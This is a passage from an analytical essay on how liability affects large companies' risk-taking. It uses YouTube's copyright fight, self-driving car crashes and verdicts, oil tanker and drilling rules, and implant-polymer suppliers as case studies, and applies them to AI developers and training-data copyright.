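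Lawsuits were only one consideration. Ethan Anderson, a product manager, listed ten reasons to keep screening, including Google's motto ("Don't be evil"), the difficulty of making deals with studios while hosting pirated copies of their work, and the belief that Google should win by building a better product. Another presentation described relying on the DMCA as "risky" because the law could be overturned. Google's lawyers cited that passage to show that Google's staff thought YouTube was complying with the law as it stood.

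Around 1 September 2006, Google stopped checking most videos before publishing them. It said that screening was inefficient, did not work well and annoyed users, and that it had dropped the practice only for videos shorter than 11 minutes. It replaced screening with a way for users to report material such as pornography and an automatic takedown tool for copyright owners. Google's reasons for dropping screening are plausible because its employees had been watching every upload. But the problems with screening had existed all along, and Google made the change only after YouTube had overtaken Google Video.

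The date is also evidence that Google did not wait for YouTube to settle the law. Robert Tur had already sued YouTube, but in January 2007 YouTube was still asking the court to apply the safe harbor. Google had changed its own policy and agreed to buy YouTube before then. YouTube had shown that viewers wanted the service and that media companies would often tolerate it or only send takedown notices. During Google's June debate, someone suggested in a message being aggressive "until either a court says no or a deal gets struck", which sounds like a plan to act before a ruling.

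### The purchase and the shares held back

Google offered to buy YouTube on 4 October 2006, announced the agreement five days later and completed the purchase on 13 November. By then Google's share price had risen, and the shares and share rights it gave for YouTube were worth $1.77 billion.

The contract put 12.5% of the shares, worth about $221 million at the closing price, in escrow, where a third party would hold them in case Google had claims against the sellers. Google's answer shows that only up to 5% of the total price, or about $88 million, was available for copyright suits, although Viacom's statement of facts gives the impression that the whole escrow was. The rest covered other problems, such as false statements in the contract. The original contract set the limit at 5% of the escrowed shares, or about $11 million. The parties corrected this in April 2007, calling it a clerical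 error, and the corrected figure matched Google's first offer.

Google argued that such clauses are routine, and pointed out that Viacom had used one when it bought Atom Entertainment. Viacom replied that the Atom clause did not mention copyright. The YouTube clause's reference to copyright suits shows that Google expected some, but the size of the holdback shows that it accepted most of the risk itself. If Google thought it had a one-in-ten chance of losing $1 billion to copyright owners, its expected liability would have been $100 million, and the holdback would have reduced that by less than $9 million.

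Google had other reasons to think the risk worth taking. Its bankers at Credit Suisse told the board that YouTube was worth about $2.7 billion in their base case, over $1 billion more than the price. Unless that estimate already allowed for lawsuits, Google could have lost a billion-dollar case and roughly broken even. The bankers listed "uncertain legal issues" among the points to consider and predicted that 60% of the videos people watched would be "premium" material such as music videos and television. Viacom treated that prediction as a warning that most viewing would involve piracy. Google answered that the owners of much premium material had permitted it on the site, or at least tolerated it.

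The Google Video emails are limited evidence about the purchase. Google said it kept that team out of the talks, so the people who complained most about YouTube's piracy did not take part in the decision. In February 2006, Chane had assumed that if Google bought YouTube, it would impose its own strict policy and accept the loss of traffic. Instead, Google largely kept YouTube's policy of acting on complaints. YouTube did not start screening videos as Google Video once had, even though its new owner was wealthy, which is evidence against the idea that the size of a company's assets is the main influence on its precautions.

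### Viacom's lawsuit

Viacom negotiated with Google from November 2006 to February 2007 over a licence for its programmes. It sued later in 2007, seeking $1 billion over more than 100,000 clips, according to E-Commerce Times. By 2010 Viacom had identified about 63,000 infringing clips, which together had more than 507 million views. Legalbrief's *Google refuses to back down in Viacom case* reported that Google's first answer relied largely on the safe harbor.

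On 23 June 2010, Stanton (2010) ruled for YouTube without a trial in *Viacom International, Inc. et al v. Youtube, Inc. et al*, holding that the safe harbor protected it against all of Viacom's infringement claims. The appeals court set aside that judgment on 5 April 2012 and sent the case back to him. But it agreed with most of his reading of the law, and Fenwick doubted in its *Copyright Alert* that Viacom still had a billion-dollar case.

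The requirement of specific knowledge made the emails Viacom cited much weaker evidence. A message calling YouTube a pirate site did not identify a clip, and a message that did identify one helped only if Viacom had sued over that clip. In October 2006, a Google manager sent colleagues a link to what Viacom called a clip of *The Colbert Report*. Google replied that an executive at Viacom's MTV Networks had sent the same clip to Viacom colleagues three days earlier, and that Viacom had not sued over it. Google also accused Viacom of secretly uploading its own clips as advertising, sometimes from copy shops to avoid being traced. If so, YouTube's staff could not have known which Viacom clips were unauthorised.

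YouTube renewed its request for judgment in March 2013, arguing that it had lacked actual or red-flag knowledge of any of the clips in the suit (YouTube, 2013). Stanton ruled for YouTube again that year, and Viacom appealed. According to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Viacom v. YouTube*, the two companies announced a settlement in March 2014 and said that no money had changed hands. Google had paid for about seven years of litigation, but it kept YouTube and paid Viacom no damages.

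### From claims to shared revenue

While the case continued, YouTube developed Content ID, a system that compares uploads with reference copies supplied by copyright owners. When the system finds a match, the owner can block the video or leave it up and take a share of the advertising revenue. An owner who earns money from an unauthorised clip has less reason to sue over it.

Viacom accused Google of "holding copyright protection as ransom for a license", according to Computerwoche's *Google, Viacom Snarl at Each Other Over YouTube Case*. Viacom said YouTube would apply its earlier filtering to Viacom's programmes only if Viacom agreed to license them. YouTube denied withholding filters from owners who would not license their work.

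Filtering also carried a legal risk. When Google said that YouTube had removed millions of videos without waiting for complaints, Viacom answered that this proved YouTube could control infringement when it wanted to. A host that could control infringement and profited directly from it would lose the safe harbor, so each improvement in filtering gave Viacom another argument.

### Bertelsmann and Napster

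A large company can be sued without buying the start-up. The German media group Bertelsmann lent money to Napster, a music file-sharing service that record companies were already suing. After Napster lost in court and went bankrupt, music companies sued Bertelsmann, claiming that its money had kept the infringement going.

Bertelsmann lent money to Napster instead of buying it, but this gave Bertelsmann no reliable protection from copyright claims, and Napster's bankruptcy made it a more attractive target. Google was more directly exposed because it owned all of YouTube, but YouTube had a defence that worked. For a company considering a deal with a legally risky start-up, the strength of the start-up's defence may matter more than whether the deal is a loan, a licence or a purchase.

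## Driverless cars and who pays for a crash

Liability for a car crash depends first on who was driving. The driver used to be a person, whose insurer usually paid. Now that software can steer and brake, a carmaker can influence who counts as the driver by telling customers whether they must keep watching the road.

Volvo promised to accept liability for crashes involving its self-driving cars years before it had one to sell. Audi built a car that could drive itself in traffic jams but then dropped the feature, while Mercedes sold a similar feature for use in limited conditions. Tesla's software worked on far more roads, but Tesla told drivers they remained responsible. Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, removed the driver. If Shavell's argument explained these decisions, the richest companies should have been the most reluctant to release self-driving systems.

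### Driver or system

The engineering body SAE International grades automation by level, and three of its levels matter here.

| Level | What the person must do | Who usually answers for a driving mistake | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: driver assistance | Watch the road constantly | The driver | Tesla's Autopilot |
| 3: conditional automation | Take over when the car asks | The manufacturer, while the system drives | Mercedes's Drive Pilot |
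| 4: high automation | Nothing, within the permitted area | The company running the system | Waymo's robotaxis |

Automuse's *Audi can't upgrade A8 to Level 3 autonomous driving* explains that liability at Level 2 remains with the driver. Calling a system Level 2 therefore makes a court less likely to blame the maker. But the driver's liability covers only driving mistakes, and the maker can still face a product liability claim over the car's design or warnings.

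Level 3 systems create an awkward handover between car and driver. Mercedes's Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds to take control after a warning. If the car hits something five seconds after the warning, the system was still driving. After twelve seconds, Mercedes can reasonably blame the driver, though the driver may argue that the warning was too quiet.

The automation level is also partly a commercial choice. A company with excellent software could still sell it as Level 2 to keep its customers legally responsible. Another might require supervision because its software makes a dangerous mistake every few hundred miles. Both would print the same warning in the manual, so a reader couldn't tell from the warning which reason applied.

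### The promises of 2015

In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode (Korosec, 2015, *Volvo CEO*). The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes* reported that Google and Mercedes made similar promises within days, but only for crashes in which their technology was at fault. Volvo stated no such condition, though it presumably did not mean to pay when another driver ran into its car.

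Erik Coelingh, a senior safety engineer at Volvo, explained the promise in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*. He said it was not reasonable to make the customer pay if Volvo made a mistake in designing the brakes or writing the software. Product liability law already makes carmakers pay for many mistakes of that kind, so the promise added less than it seemed to. It mainly reassured buyers, who won't pay much for a car that lets them read while it drives if they could be sued when it crashes. Samuelsson also used the occasion to ask lawmakers to settle who was liable.

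The promises cost the three companies nothing at the time because none of them was selling a car that the promises covered. When Mercedes withdrew Drive Pilot in January 2026, Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* described it as the only system of its kind in the country. So Volvo still had no such car on the American market more than ten years after its promise.

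### Audi and Mercedes

Audi announced its Level 3 system, Traffic Jam Pilot, with the 2017 A8 saloon. It was meant to let the driver read or watch a film in heavy traffic on divided motorways at up to 60 km/h. In April 2020 the company abandoned the system for the A8, as Automotive News Europe's *Audi quits bid to give A8 Level 3 autonomy* (2020) first reported.

According to *Audi A8 won’t bring Traffic Jam Pilot this generation* (2020), Audi's development chief, Hans-Joachim Rothenpieler, said the company had struggled to get approval for a function that would transfer liability from the driver to the manufacturer. That could mean that Audi feared the liability, or that regulators had no procedure for approving such a car. Audi's own statement, in Autovista24's *Audi A8 will not feature level 3 autonomy* (2020), supports the second reading, because it said no legal framework existed anywhere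 in the world for approving the function in a mass-produced car. Germany had already passed a law in 2017 that let drivers hand over control, so Audi had some idea who would be responsible but could not get permission to sell cars with the function.

The delay ended Audi's plan to release the system in the A8, because the car was well into its production run and due for a facelift the following year. Audi had tied the system to a car with a fixed period on sale, so it could not wait for the law as easily as a company that can release software on any date.

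Cost may also have mattered. Electrek reported that a teardown of the A8 showed the system depended on four separate processors, a costly and unwieldy arrangement. Audi had earlier ruled out an American launch, and Jalopnik's *Audi Bails On 'Traffic Jam Pilot' Driver Assist For Us Americans* quotes the company citing differing state and federal rules, infrastructure and "customer training".

According to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026), Mercedes offered a Level 3 system called Drive Pilot from 2021 on two expensive models, for an extra €6,000 to €9,000. After an update, it worked at up to 95 km/h on motorways, but only under certain conditions, such as good weather and another vehicle ahead.

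Those conditions kept the likely cost of crashes low. The car-market figures in Dawid and Muehlheusser's timing model imply about $2,900 of accident damage per car each year. If Drive Pilot did 5% of a car's driving and crashed as often as a person, Mercedes would owe about $145 a year, or $1,450 over ten years, well below what it charged for Drive Pilot. But a single American verdict could upset this calculation. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, which equals the price of Drive Pilot on more than 20,000 cars.

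The conditions also made Drive Pilot less useful. Mercedes paused it because of rising costs, limited usability and supplier changes, according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. American buyers of the 2026 S-Class get an advanced Level 2 system instead.

Mercedes's plans are better evidence of its motives than its explanation is. WardsAuto reports that the company is moving its engineers to a Level 3 system that works at up to 81 mph and to a driverless Level 4 system, which it is already testing on public roads in Abu Dhabi. A company retreating from liability would not choose those projects, because crashes at higher speeds do more damage and a car with no driver leaves nobody else to blame. Mercedes seems to have concluded that customers would not pay enough for a system they could seldom use.

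### Uber and Cruise

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian, and that Vasquez had been looking at her phone.

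Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for a sum it did not disclose. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. They did charge Vasquez, the human supervisor, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was the only person a court punished, even though the software had made the first mistake. Uber suspended its road tests after the crash and sold its self-driving division to the start-up Aurora in December 2020.

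On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, the self-driving subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first public statements left out the dragging. Its staff played regulators a video of the crash but did not tell them about the dragging. On 24 October California suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

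Cruise later agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of submitting a false one. These fines were trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise by the time it stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024. Losing the permits did far more damage because, as with an injunction, GM could not pay to keep the cars on the road.

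GM said it abandoned the project because expanding the business would take too much time and money and competition was growing. That is believable, given that the project had already cost $10 billion, but the crash had made it slower and more expensive. The legal consequences probably contributed to GM's decision through delay and lost trust rather than damages.

### The verdict against Tesla

Tesla sells its more advanced software as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. A footnote in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) warns that the software requires active driver supervision and does not make the vehicle autonomous. Autopilot, the simpler system, came with a similar warning, but this did not protect Tesla from liability in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

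On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

A federal jury found Tesla partly liable on 1 August 2025. According to *Commitments and Contingencies*, part of Tesla's annual report, the jury set compensation at $129 million and put 67% of the fault on McGee, who had already settled, and 33% on Tesla. Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million.

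The plaintiffs argued that the car should have had a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which other business groups joined, replies that none of these features was customary or widely available in 2019. It adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause a collision behind it.

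The braking objection is reasonable, but the other two features already existed. GM's Super Cruise, sold since 2017, monitored the driver with a camera and worked only on mapped motorways. Tesla could argue that one rival's design did not establish an industry custom, while the plaintiffs could argue that it proved a safer design was possible.

The harder disagreement is over causation. The Chamber says McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features, and that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. If he would have looked for his phone in any car, the verdict punishes Tesla for offering some help. If he bent down because he trusted Autopilot, then Autopilot contributed to the crash. The jury accepted the second explanation, and in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal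 reported.

Tesla appealed. The plaintiffs answer that the jury heard enough evidence that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The argument matters to other companies because a maker can correct misleading advertising without removing a useful feature. The appeal was still open in November, when Tesla again blamed McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

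Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to throw out the verdict or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Applied to Tesla's $43 million share, that cap would reduce the total to about $170 million.

### What changed after the verdict

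Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million before the trial, according to Carrier Management (2025). If Tesla expected a defeat to cost $243 million, then, ignoring legal fees, refusing made financial sense only if it put its chance of losing below about one in four. That estimate would not have been absurd, because Tesla had won two Autopilot trials in California in 2023 (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Settles Another Fatal Crash Lawsuit Ahead of Jury Trial*, 2025).

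Within weeks of the verdict, Tesla settled two California cases over 2019 deaths, both due for trial the next month. By February 2026 it had settled at least four Autopilot cases since the verdict, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. Chen (2026) reported in *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* that Tesla settled another case in June, over a 2023 crash in Arizona in which a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian.

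Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* covers another settlement, over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph in 2023. A judge had already found the name "Autopilot" plausibly misleading and allowed claims over Elon Musk's public statements to proceed. Electrek concludes that Tesla is paying to keep such evidence from juries. That may be right, but Tesla had also settled several cases before the verdict, and the terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much the verdict raised the price of settling.

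Tesla has not abandoned new safety features since the verdict, although the Chamber predicts that verdicts like this one will make companies do so. Tesla (2026) told investors that it was still improving and deploying FSD (Supervised), expanding the Robotaxi service it had launched in June 2025, and starting pilot production of a purpose-built robotaxi. The $243 million verdict equals about half of one percent of the $44.74 billion Tesla held in cash and short-term investments at the end of March. Tesla has set aside only what it calls an "immaterial" amount for the case. The appeal might still succeed, so the verdict may not yet have had its full effect on Tesla's plans.

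### Whether the richest companies moved last

Alphabet is far richer than Uber was, and it has gone further than any of the companies above in removing the driver. By September 2026 its robotaxis had covered 270 million autonomous miles (Waymo, 2026). Tesla was a much smaller company when it introduced Autopilot in 2015, which fits Shavell's argument, but it kept expanding the system after it became rich. GM's driver camera fits the argument better, since GM was larger and took more care over a similar product.

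Waymo moves carefully. It says its system goes through a formal safety review before deployment on public roads. In July 2026 it announced driverless service in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, at first only for its own employees (Quartz, 2026). By October anyone in San Diego or Tampa could hail a ride (Waymo, 2026). Starting with employees limits the number of strangers a fault could hurt and gives engineers time to find it. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that expansion is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Legal uncertainty therefore slows the company, though the uncertainty seems to be more about permission to operate than about the cost of a crash.

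Waymo's business model also suits a company that is responsible for its software. Waymo runs the cars as a service, earns money on every trip and can stop the service if it finds a dangerous fault. Mercedes was paid once for each car, then remained responsible for a system whose owner might keep it for fifteen years. This difference may explain more than the companies' wealth does, although Waymo could also take on harder roads because its equipment did not have to fit into a car that a private buyer could afford.

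Liability probably has its clearest effect on the choice between Level 2 and Level 3. S&P Global Mobility (2026) expects advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 through 2030, partly because Level 3 brings heavier legal exposure, narrower operating limits and more complex validation. That fits the timing model, but Level 2 is also easier to sell across many countries and car models, so carmakers would probably favour it even if courts treated both levels alike.

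## Oil, chemicals and medical implants: measured effects of liability

Only a handful of companies have sold self-driving cars, and each had several reasons for what it did, so the effect of liability is hard to isolate. In older industries, a new law or a wave of lawsuits has sometimes changed the liability of many firms at once, and economists can compare those firms with similar ones that the change did not affect.

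The results seem to conflict, partly because a large company can respond to higher liability in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose courts start to hold a chemical company responsible for illnesses among people who use its solvent. The company can pay a small contractor to make the solvent, stop selling it, or change the recipe. Each choice reduces the company's own output of the dangerous solvent, but the consequences differ. If a contractor makes it, users face at least as much danger, and the contractor has less money to compensate them. If the company stops selling it, customers must find a substitute or stop making the products that require it. If the company changes the recipe, customers can still buy a solvent, and it is safer to use.

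### Small firms in hazardous industries

*Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) studied hazards that take years to cause disease. A worker who breathes a carcinogen today may fall ill in twenty years. By then a small employer may have paid out its profits and closed, while a large one will probably still be there to sue. Large companies therefore have a reason to hand dangerous tasks to small ones.

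Ringleb and Wiggins linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to the entry of small corporations into risky sectors. Their main estimate, quoted in Brooks's *Liability and Organizational Choice* (2002), was that the incentive to evade liability had led to "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small corporations in the American economy.

Other changes could have contributed to this very large effect. Around 1970, the United States created federal regulators for workplace safety and pollution, so large companies may have shed some of the same tasks to avoid regulation. A count of firms also doesn't show who did the dangerous work before.

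*Accidents Waiting to Happen* tests the idea using state toxic waste laws, which differed in how far they made polluters strictly liable. Strict liability made accidental releases rarer and less severe, once the analysis allowed for the possibility that pollution influenced which states adopted the rule. Riskier processes may have moved to existing small firms without increasing the number of small firms, which makes the 20% figure doubtful.

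Moving the work can also make it more dangerous. Brooks describes James Rebitzer's research on the petrochemical industry, where employer liability encouraged large companies to have contractors train and supervise some workers, even though the large companies were often better placed to do both.

### Oil tankers after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. The Act raised the lowest federal liability limit for a tanker from $250,000 to $10 million and let states impose greater liability. Twenty of the 23 coastal states set no limit on what a company might owe. Tanker owners warned that single-ship companies with few assets would replace the large carriers.

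Brooks found the opposite in records from the US Army Corps of Engineers. In 1989, vessels operated by about twenty of the largest oil companies carried 28.8% of the crude oil shipped by water within the United States. Their share rose to 62.2% in 1990 and was 66.7% in 1996. Brooks compared this with Britain, where the law did not change in the same way. The large companies' domestic tanker shipments there rose by 12% in 1990 and fell back the next year, while in the United States they rose by 114%.

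His explanation is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for harm that another party caused. In his example, an accident does $1,000 of damage. An oil company that ships its own oil takes full care and expects a profit of $79. An independent carrier with only $500 to lose takes less care, which doubles the chance of an accident. Hiring that carrier would give the two firms a higher joint profit, $86, because the victims bear half the damage. If there is a chance q that a court makes the oil company pay whatever the carrier can't, the joint profit falls to 86 − 10q dollars, so the company ships its own oil if q is above 70%.

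If the damage doubles to $2,000, the oil company expects $69 from doing the work itself and 86 − 30q from hiring the carrier. The break-even value of q falls to about 57%, so a company that puts q at 60% would stop hiring the carrier when the damage doubled. At 20%, however, the doubling raises the advantage of hiring the carrier from $5 to $11. Higher liability can push dangerous work towards small firms or away from them, depending on how often courts make the large company pay for the small one.

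The jump in 1990 looks too big for the Act alone to explain. The president signed it on 18 August, and even if the large companies had kept their 1989 share until then and carried every barrel for the rest of the year, their 1990 share would have been only about 55%. They may have acted early, since states were already tightening their laws, or the records may have changed in some way. The large companies' share of American tanker capacity stayed at about 31% through 1991 and rose to 42% by 1996. That slower rise is easier to believe, although it happened because the independents' fleet shrank faster than the large companies' fleet did. Brooks also says he can't separate the effect of vicarious liability from that of larger payments.

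A senior representative of Chevron's shipping business told Brooks that managing its own transport was the best way to minimise the risk of liability for a spill. But Amoco left the tanker business after the Act. Exxon moved its shipping to a subsidiary called Sea-River, a name that no longer included "Exxon", and denied that it was trying to avoid liability.

### Texas drillers who had to buy insurance

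Texas tried nearly the reverse, making small firms bear more of the cost of their accidents. Many oil wells belong to firms with only one or a few wells, according to UCSD Economics' *Assistant Professor Judd Boomhower on Environmental Damage Regulation*, and such a firm can go bankrupt instead of paying to clean up contaminated groundwater. A 2001 law required drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, according to the American Economic Association (2019). Insurers based premiums partly on each driller's safety record. In Shavell's formula, a small driller's limited assets no longer reduced its expected costs as much.

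In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large drillers responded. The small firms' environmental record improved substantially, and they produced less. Most of the production they gave up moved to larger firms with better records, while some high-cost production stopped. One would expect this if some small firms had been running wells that were profitable only because the firms would never pay for the clean-up.

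The main problem with comparing firms by size is that other events can also hurt small firms more. A fall in the oil price, for instance, would push out small, high-cost drillers too. The policy also relied on insurers being able to estimate the cost of a leaking well, and compulsory insurance for AI developers would require insurers to estimate the cost of harm from a model.

### Liability and research spending

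In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied whether liability leads manufacturers to develop new products or abandon them. They compared large American firms' liability costs with their research and development spending as a share of sales from 1980 to 1984. At the average level of liability costs, liability raised that share by 15%, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 2% of its sales on research and development would have spent 2.3%.

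The relationship between liability costs and research was positive when those costs were low to moderate and negative when they were very high. It was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which suggests that companies were redesigning their products because courts had become more willing to find designs defective. Viscusi argues in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* that when liability costs are very high, a company often does best to withdraw a product or not introduce it.

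The main weakness is that innovation may lead to lawsuits, as well as the reverse. Viscusi reports that industries with rapid technological change or many patents have high liability costs relative to sales, and he concedes that it is difficult to separate cause from effect. Research spending is also an imperfect measure of safety, since a new product can create new dangers.

Some evidence suggests that liability can encourage innovation. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, summarise their earlier finding that medical-device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Doctors who are less exposed to lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries.

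### Why DuPont stopped supplying implant makers

Liability clearly reduced innovation in one case covered by the same Galasso and Luo draft, but the companies that stopped innovating were not the ones whose liability had risen most.

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983, and surgeons liked it. Several years later they found that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. After Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990, 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied the polymer for the implants.

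DuPont supplied about five cents' worth of material for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in total. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million. If its revenue was $3,000, it supplied material for 60,000 implants and would have had to charge about $670 more per implant to cover the cost of the litigation.

DuPont could have expected to pay no damages and still regretted selling to Vitek, because winning the lawsuits cost so much. After Vitek went bankrupt, people thought DuPont was worth suing because it was wealthy.

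Suppliers like DuPont had little reason to accept that risk because they sold so little material for implants. An industry report put the market for implant polymers at 0.005% of the revenue from other industries. At that rate, a company with $10 billion in other sales would earn $500,000 a year from implants, and one repeat of DuPont's litigation would cost as much as 80 years of that revenue. A small firm that made polymers only for implants would have lost its whole business by leaving the market, and plaintiffs could have collected less from it. Rich, diversified suppliers would therefore probably leave first.

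DuPont refused to supply material for permanent implants, which the industry defines as ones that stay in the body for more than 30 days. It kept its old policy for other medical devices. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning also stopped supplying makers of permanent implants in 1992, during a separate wave of lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In a survey for the same industry report, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. The suppliers' withdrawals were real, but the survey may overstate the problem because the device makers' trade association commissioned the report and one of the association's executives told the Senate about the shortage.

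A supplier could instead have raised its price, but in the draft's model this works only if the expected loss from liability is low enough. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for a unit of polymer is spread evenly from $0 to $100, and the polymer costs nothing to make. Without liability, the supplier's most profitable price is $50, and half of the makers buy. If liability adds an expected loss of $20 per unit, the most profitable price rises to $60 and 40% buy. Once the expected loss passes $100, no maker would pay enough to cover it, and the supplier leaves.

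Suppliers also couldn't easily charge implant makers more than other buyers, because implant makers could often get the same polymer through wholesalers. Some suppliers that stayed in the market demanded strong indemnities and proof that the buyer had the insurance or assets to honour them. For many others, negotiating such contracts with small customers probably cost more than the sales were worth.

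### The damage to implant makers

Galasso and Luo measured the effect of liability on implants using American medical-device patents applied for between 1985 and 1995. They compared other medical-device categories with narrow technical categories in which at least 80% of patents concerned implants. They excluded jaw and breast implants, because problems with those products could have discouraged inventors directly. The two groups followed similar trends until 1990, after which implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other categories. Galasso and Luo also found a large fall in implant innovation in the published version of the study (2022).

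Patenting might also have declined because patients became wary of all implants, or because the makers feared lawsuits against themselves. To check this, the draft compares American firms with foreign ones, which faced similar demand and similar lawsuits but could more easily buy polymers abroad. Patenting by the American firms fell relative to patenting by the foreign firms. The decline also appeared among firms of every size and in FDA approvals of new devices. These checks make a shortage of materials the most likely cause, though the comparison with foreign firms relies on industry accounts of who could still get supplies.

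The suppliers suffered little, and even DuPont did not reduce its polymer patenting. Galasso and Luo estimate that losing the devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year. That figure leaves out the injuries some of those devices would have caused, and Vitek's implant had also seemed useful for several years.

Suing the device makers themselves has a narrower effect. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) found that when leading device companies were sued, they and others selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products but did not slow their patenting. The decline did not spread to other kinds of device. A polymer supplier's withdrawal did more damage because heart valves, sutures and pacemakers all depended on the same few suppliers.

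### The 1998 exemption for suppliers

Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which created a safe harbor for suppliers of raw materials. It exempted them from liability as long as they took no part in designing or producing the implant, but left implant makers liable.

American courts already tended to protect suppliers of sound materials that someone else had turned into dangerous products, and DuPont had won its trials. The Act therefore probably helped suppliers mainly by giving them a way to avoid years of litigation. It left patients worse off, because they could no longer seek money from an exempt supplier if the maker of a faulty implant went bankrupt.

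Implant patenting recovered gradually, relative to patenting of other devices, four to five years after the Act. Galasso and Luo call this analysis illustrative, and with such a long delay, something besides the Act may have contributed to the recovery. Patenting did not rise above its old level, which suggests that inventors had abandoned projects in the early 1990s rather than postponed them.

### Which conditions hold for AI

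Galasso and Luo expect large suppliers to withdraw when harm is hard to predict and many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt. They name AI as a field where this could happen. Both conditions hold for a company that sells access to a general-purpose model. A start-up can build a therapy app on that model, much as Vitek built implants from DuPont's polymer, and injured users might collect little from the start-up. If therapy apps bring in a tiny share of the model's revenue, its owner has good reason to ban them.

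But an AI company has more control than DuPont had. It can write restrictions into its standard terms, monitor how customers use the model, and cut off one customer while still supplying the rest. That control may also make the company easier to sue. DuPont could say that it knew little about jaw implants, but an AI company that monitors a therapy app may learn that the app is harming people. Garcia's case against Google relied partly on what Google allegedly knew.

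Redesign should also be easier for AI companies, because they can update a model on their servers after customers have started using it, while DuPont could not replace the polymer already in a patient's jaw. If Viscusi and Moore's pattern holds for AI, whether liability would encourage such changes depends partly on how large it is relative to sales. Nobody has yet measured that ratio for AI companies.

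The shift of hazardous work to small firms applies least well to frontier AI. A tanker company can start with one ship and a driller with one well, but training a frontier model takes far more capital than small firms have. OpenAI needed billions of dollars from Microsoft. A large company that fears liability can't hand training to a contractor with few assets, though it can leave risky uses of a finished model to start-ups.

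## Copyright claims over training data

A company training a frontier model can't easily leave the training to a small contractor, but it does choose the training data. Books, songs and photographs make good training material, and other people own the rights to most of them. Meta, the owner of Facebook, downloaded millions of pirated books, partly because its staff believed that rivals, including much smaller ones, had already done the same. Shavell's argument suggests instead that start-ups would copy such works without permission while large companies held back.

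### Why training can infringe copyright

A copyright owner has the exclusive right to reproduce a work. To train a language model on a novel, engineers download the file, store it, clean it and convert it into the units of text that the model processes, making new copies in the process. The owner can object to those copies even if the finished model never repeats a sentence of the novel. An honest mistake is no defence, so the rule resembles strict liability, although a company's state of mind affects how much it must pay.

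The main defence in the United States is fair use, which permits some copying without permission. *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for it. A critic who quotes a paragraph of a novel does well on these factors because the review doesn't replace the book, while a website that posts the whole novel does badly.

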